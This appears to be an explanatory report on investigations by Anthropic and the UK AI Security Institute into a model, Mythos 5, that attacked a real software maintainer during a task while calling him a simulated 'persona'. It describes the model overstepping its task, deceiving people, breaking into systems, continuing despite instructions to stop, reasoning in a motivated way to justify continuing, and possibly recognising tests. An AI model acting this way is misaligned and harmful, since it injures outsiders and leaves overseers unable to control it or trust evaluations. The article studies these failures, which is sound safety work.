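Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence from inside the models was weak. Its researchers used natural language autoencoders to describe Mythos 5's activations during 234 actions in which the model had referred to a simulation. In 44 of them, or 19 per cent, the descriptions suggested that something was real. Using a second tool, they found signs of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, against 8.2 per cent in comparable text.

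These results could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down, but they have other possible explanations. One description called a payment page "real", which might mean only that the page worked. In 103 of 2,430 cases, the autoencoder found a stable sign of rationalisation in the model's answers to follow-up questions. Anthropic pointed out that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

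In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object more generally that training does not require these descriptions to be true. They accept that steering can show that an internal state affects behaviour. But this does not show that the state is a "belief", because a representation of the task's instructions could respond to steering in the same way.

Most of the evidence against the July explanation came from changing the models' inputs and observing their outputs, which doesn't require access to their activations. The work still required much more access than an ordinary chatbot user has. The researchers had complete records, could restart the models at any point, and could read the full chain of thought.

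### A second investigation reached similar conclusions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model attacked a stranger who maintained a piece of software, while referring to that person as a "persona". In this case, the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

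During a long task, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When they added a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25.

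This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement was enough. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, while the institute's additions were part of a long summary that also contained the existing plan. Anthropic's own reminders lost much of their effect after a few turns.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90 per cent of answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. The clearly invalid arguments they found all supported the conclusion that would let the model continue, which the researchers take as evidence of motivated reasoning. They add that lack of ability doesn't explain these errors, because less capable Claude models made them less often.

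"Motivated" may still suggest more than the evidence can show. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a model may not have one coherent set of beliefs, and that one part of its computation could drive an act while another represents disapproval of it. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The post's strict definition of misalignment requires a system to know that it is violating the user's intent, so the case for misalignment under that definition remains incomplete. Anthropic's September verdict uses a broader standard that includes disregarding evidence and taking reckless risks.

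### Trying to reproduce the behaviour

Reruns start partway through a series of events that another model began, so both organisations also built new exercises that started models at an earlier point. Anthropic designed tasks that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The institute ran 100 scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to complete an attack on an outsider.

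| Model | Severely harmful act (Anthropic) | Attempted attack on an outsider (UK AI Security Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 was the worst model in both sets of tests. The rates for the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, differ so much between the two sets that neither column can be taken as their rate in ordinary use. The organisations counted different acts, and Anthropic's scenarios came from an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour.

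Both replications were simulations, so they may overstate the danger. In every run where one of Anthropic's models did severe harm, it had correctly said that the situation was at least partly fake, and a model that would never attack a real company might reasonably attack a pretend one. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had made the same claim about a real person.

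Evaluation awareness could instead make the tests understate the danger. Mythos 5 mentioned that the exercise might be a test of its conduct in 2 per cent of the institute's runs, while newer Claude models mentioned this much more often. The institute therefore could not tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 came from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests.

### Why there was no warning

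Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 might behave this badly. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its scope. The model could therefore have passed the existing tests whether or not it would attack outsiders in those conditions.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised tasks designed to teach it appropriate boundaries, including impossible tasks where the right response was to stop. The other did slightly worse on alignment tests, but this faint signal was easy to dismiss because the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the version without the practice more useful, and Anthropic released it.

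The company now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model 4.1. Changing the training tests a cause more directly than comparing finished models does, but Anthropic still found no single root cause.

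### Who else can check

Anthropic has engaged METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents independently. Researchers had worried that AI companies could influence outside reviews by controlling reviewers' access and what they could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees had received access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, and that METR could publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions.

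METR does not appear to have published its findings on the Claude incidents by early December 2026. Its 5 November report is about how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

METR had already said that such an investigation needs outside experts who can run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The UK institute could run the models but lacked detailed information about training, so its suggestion that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for convenient conclusions remains a hypothesis.
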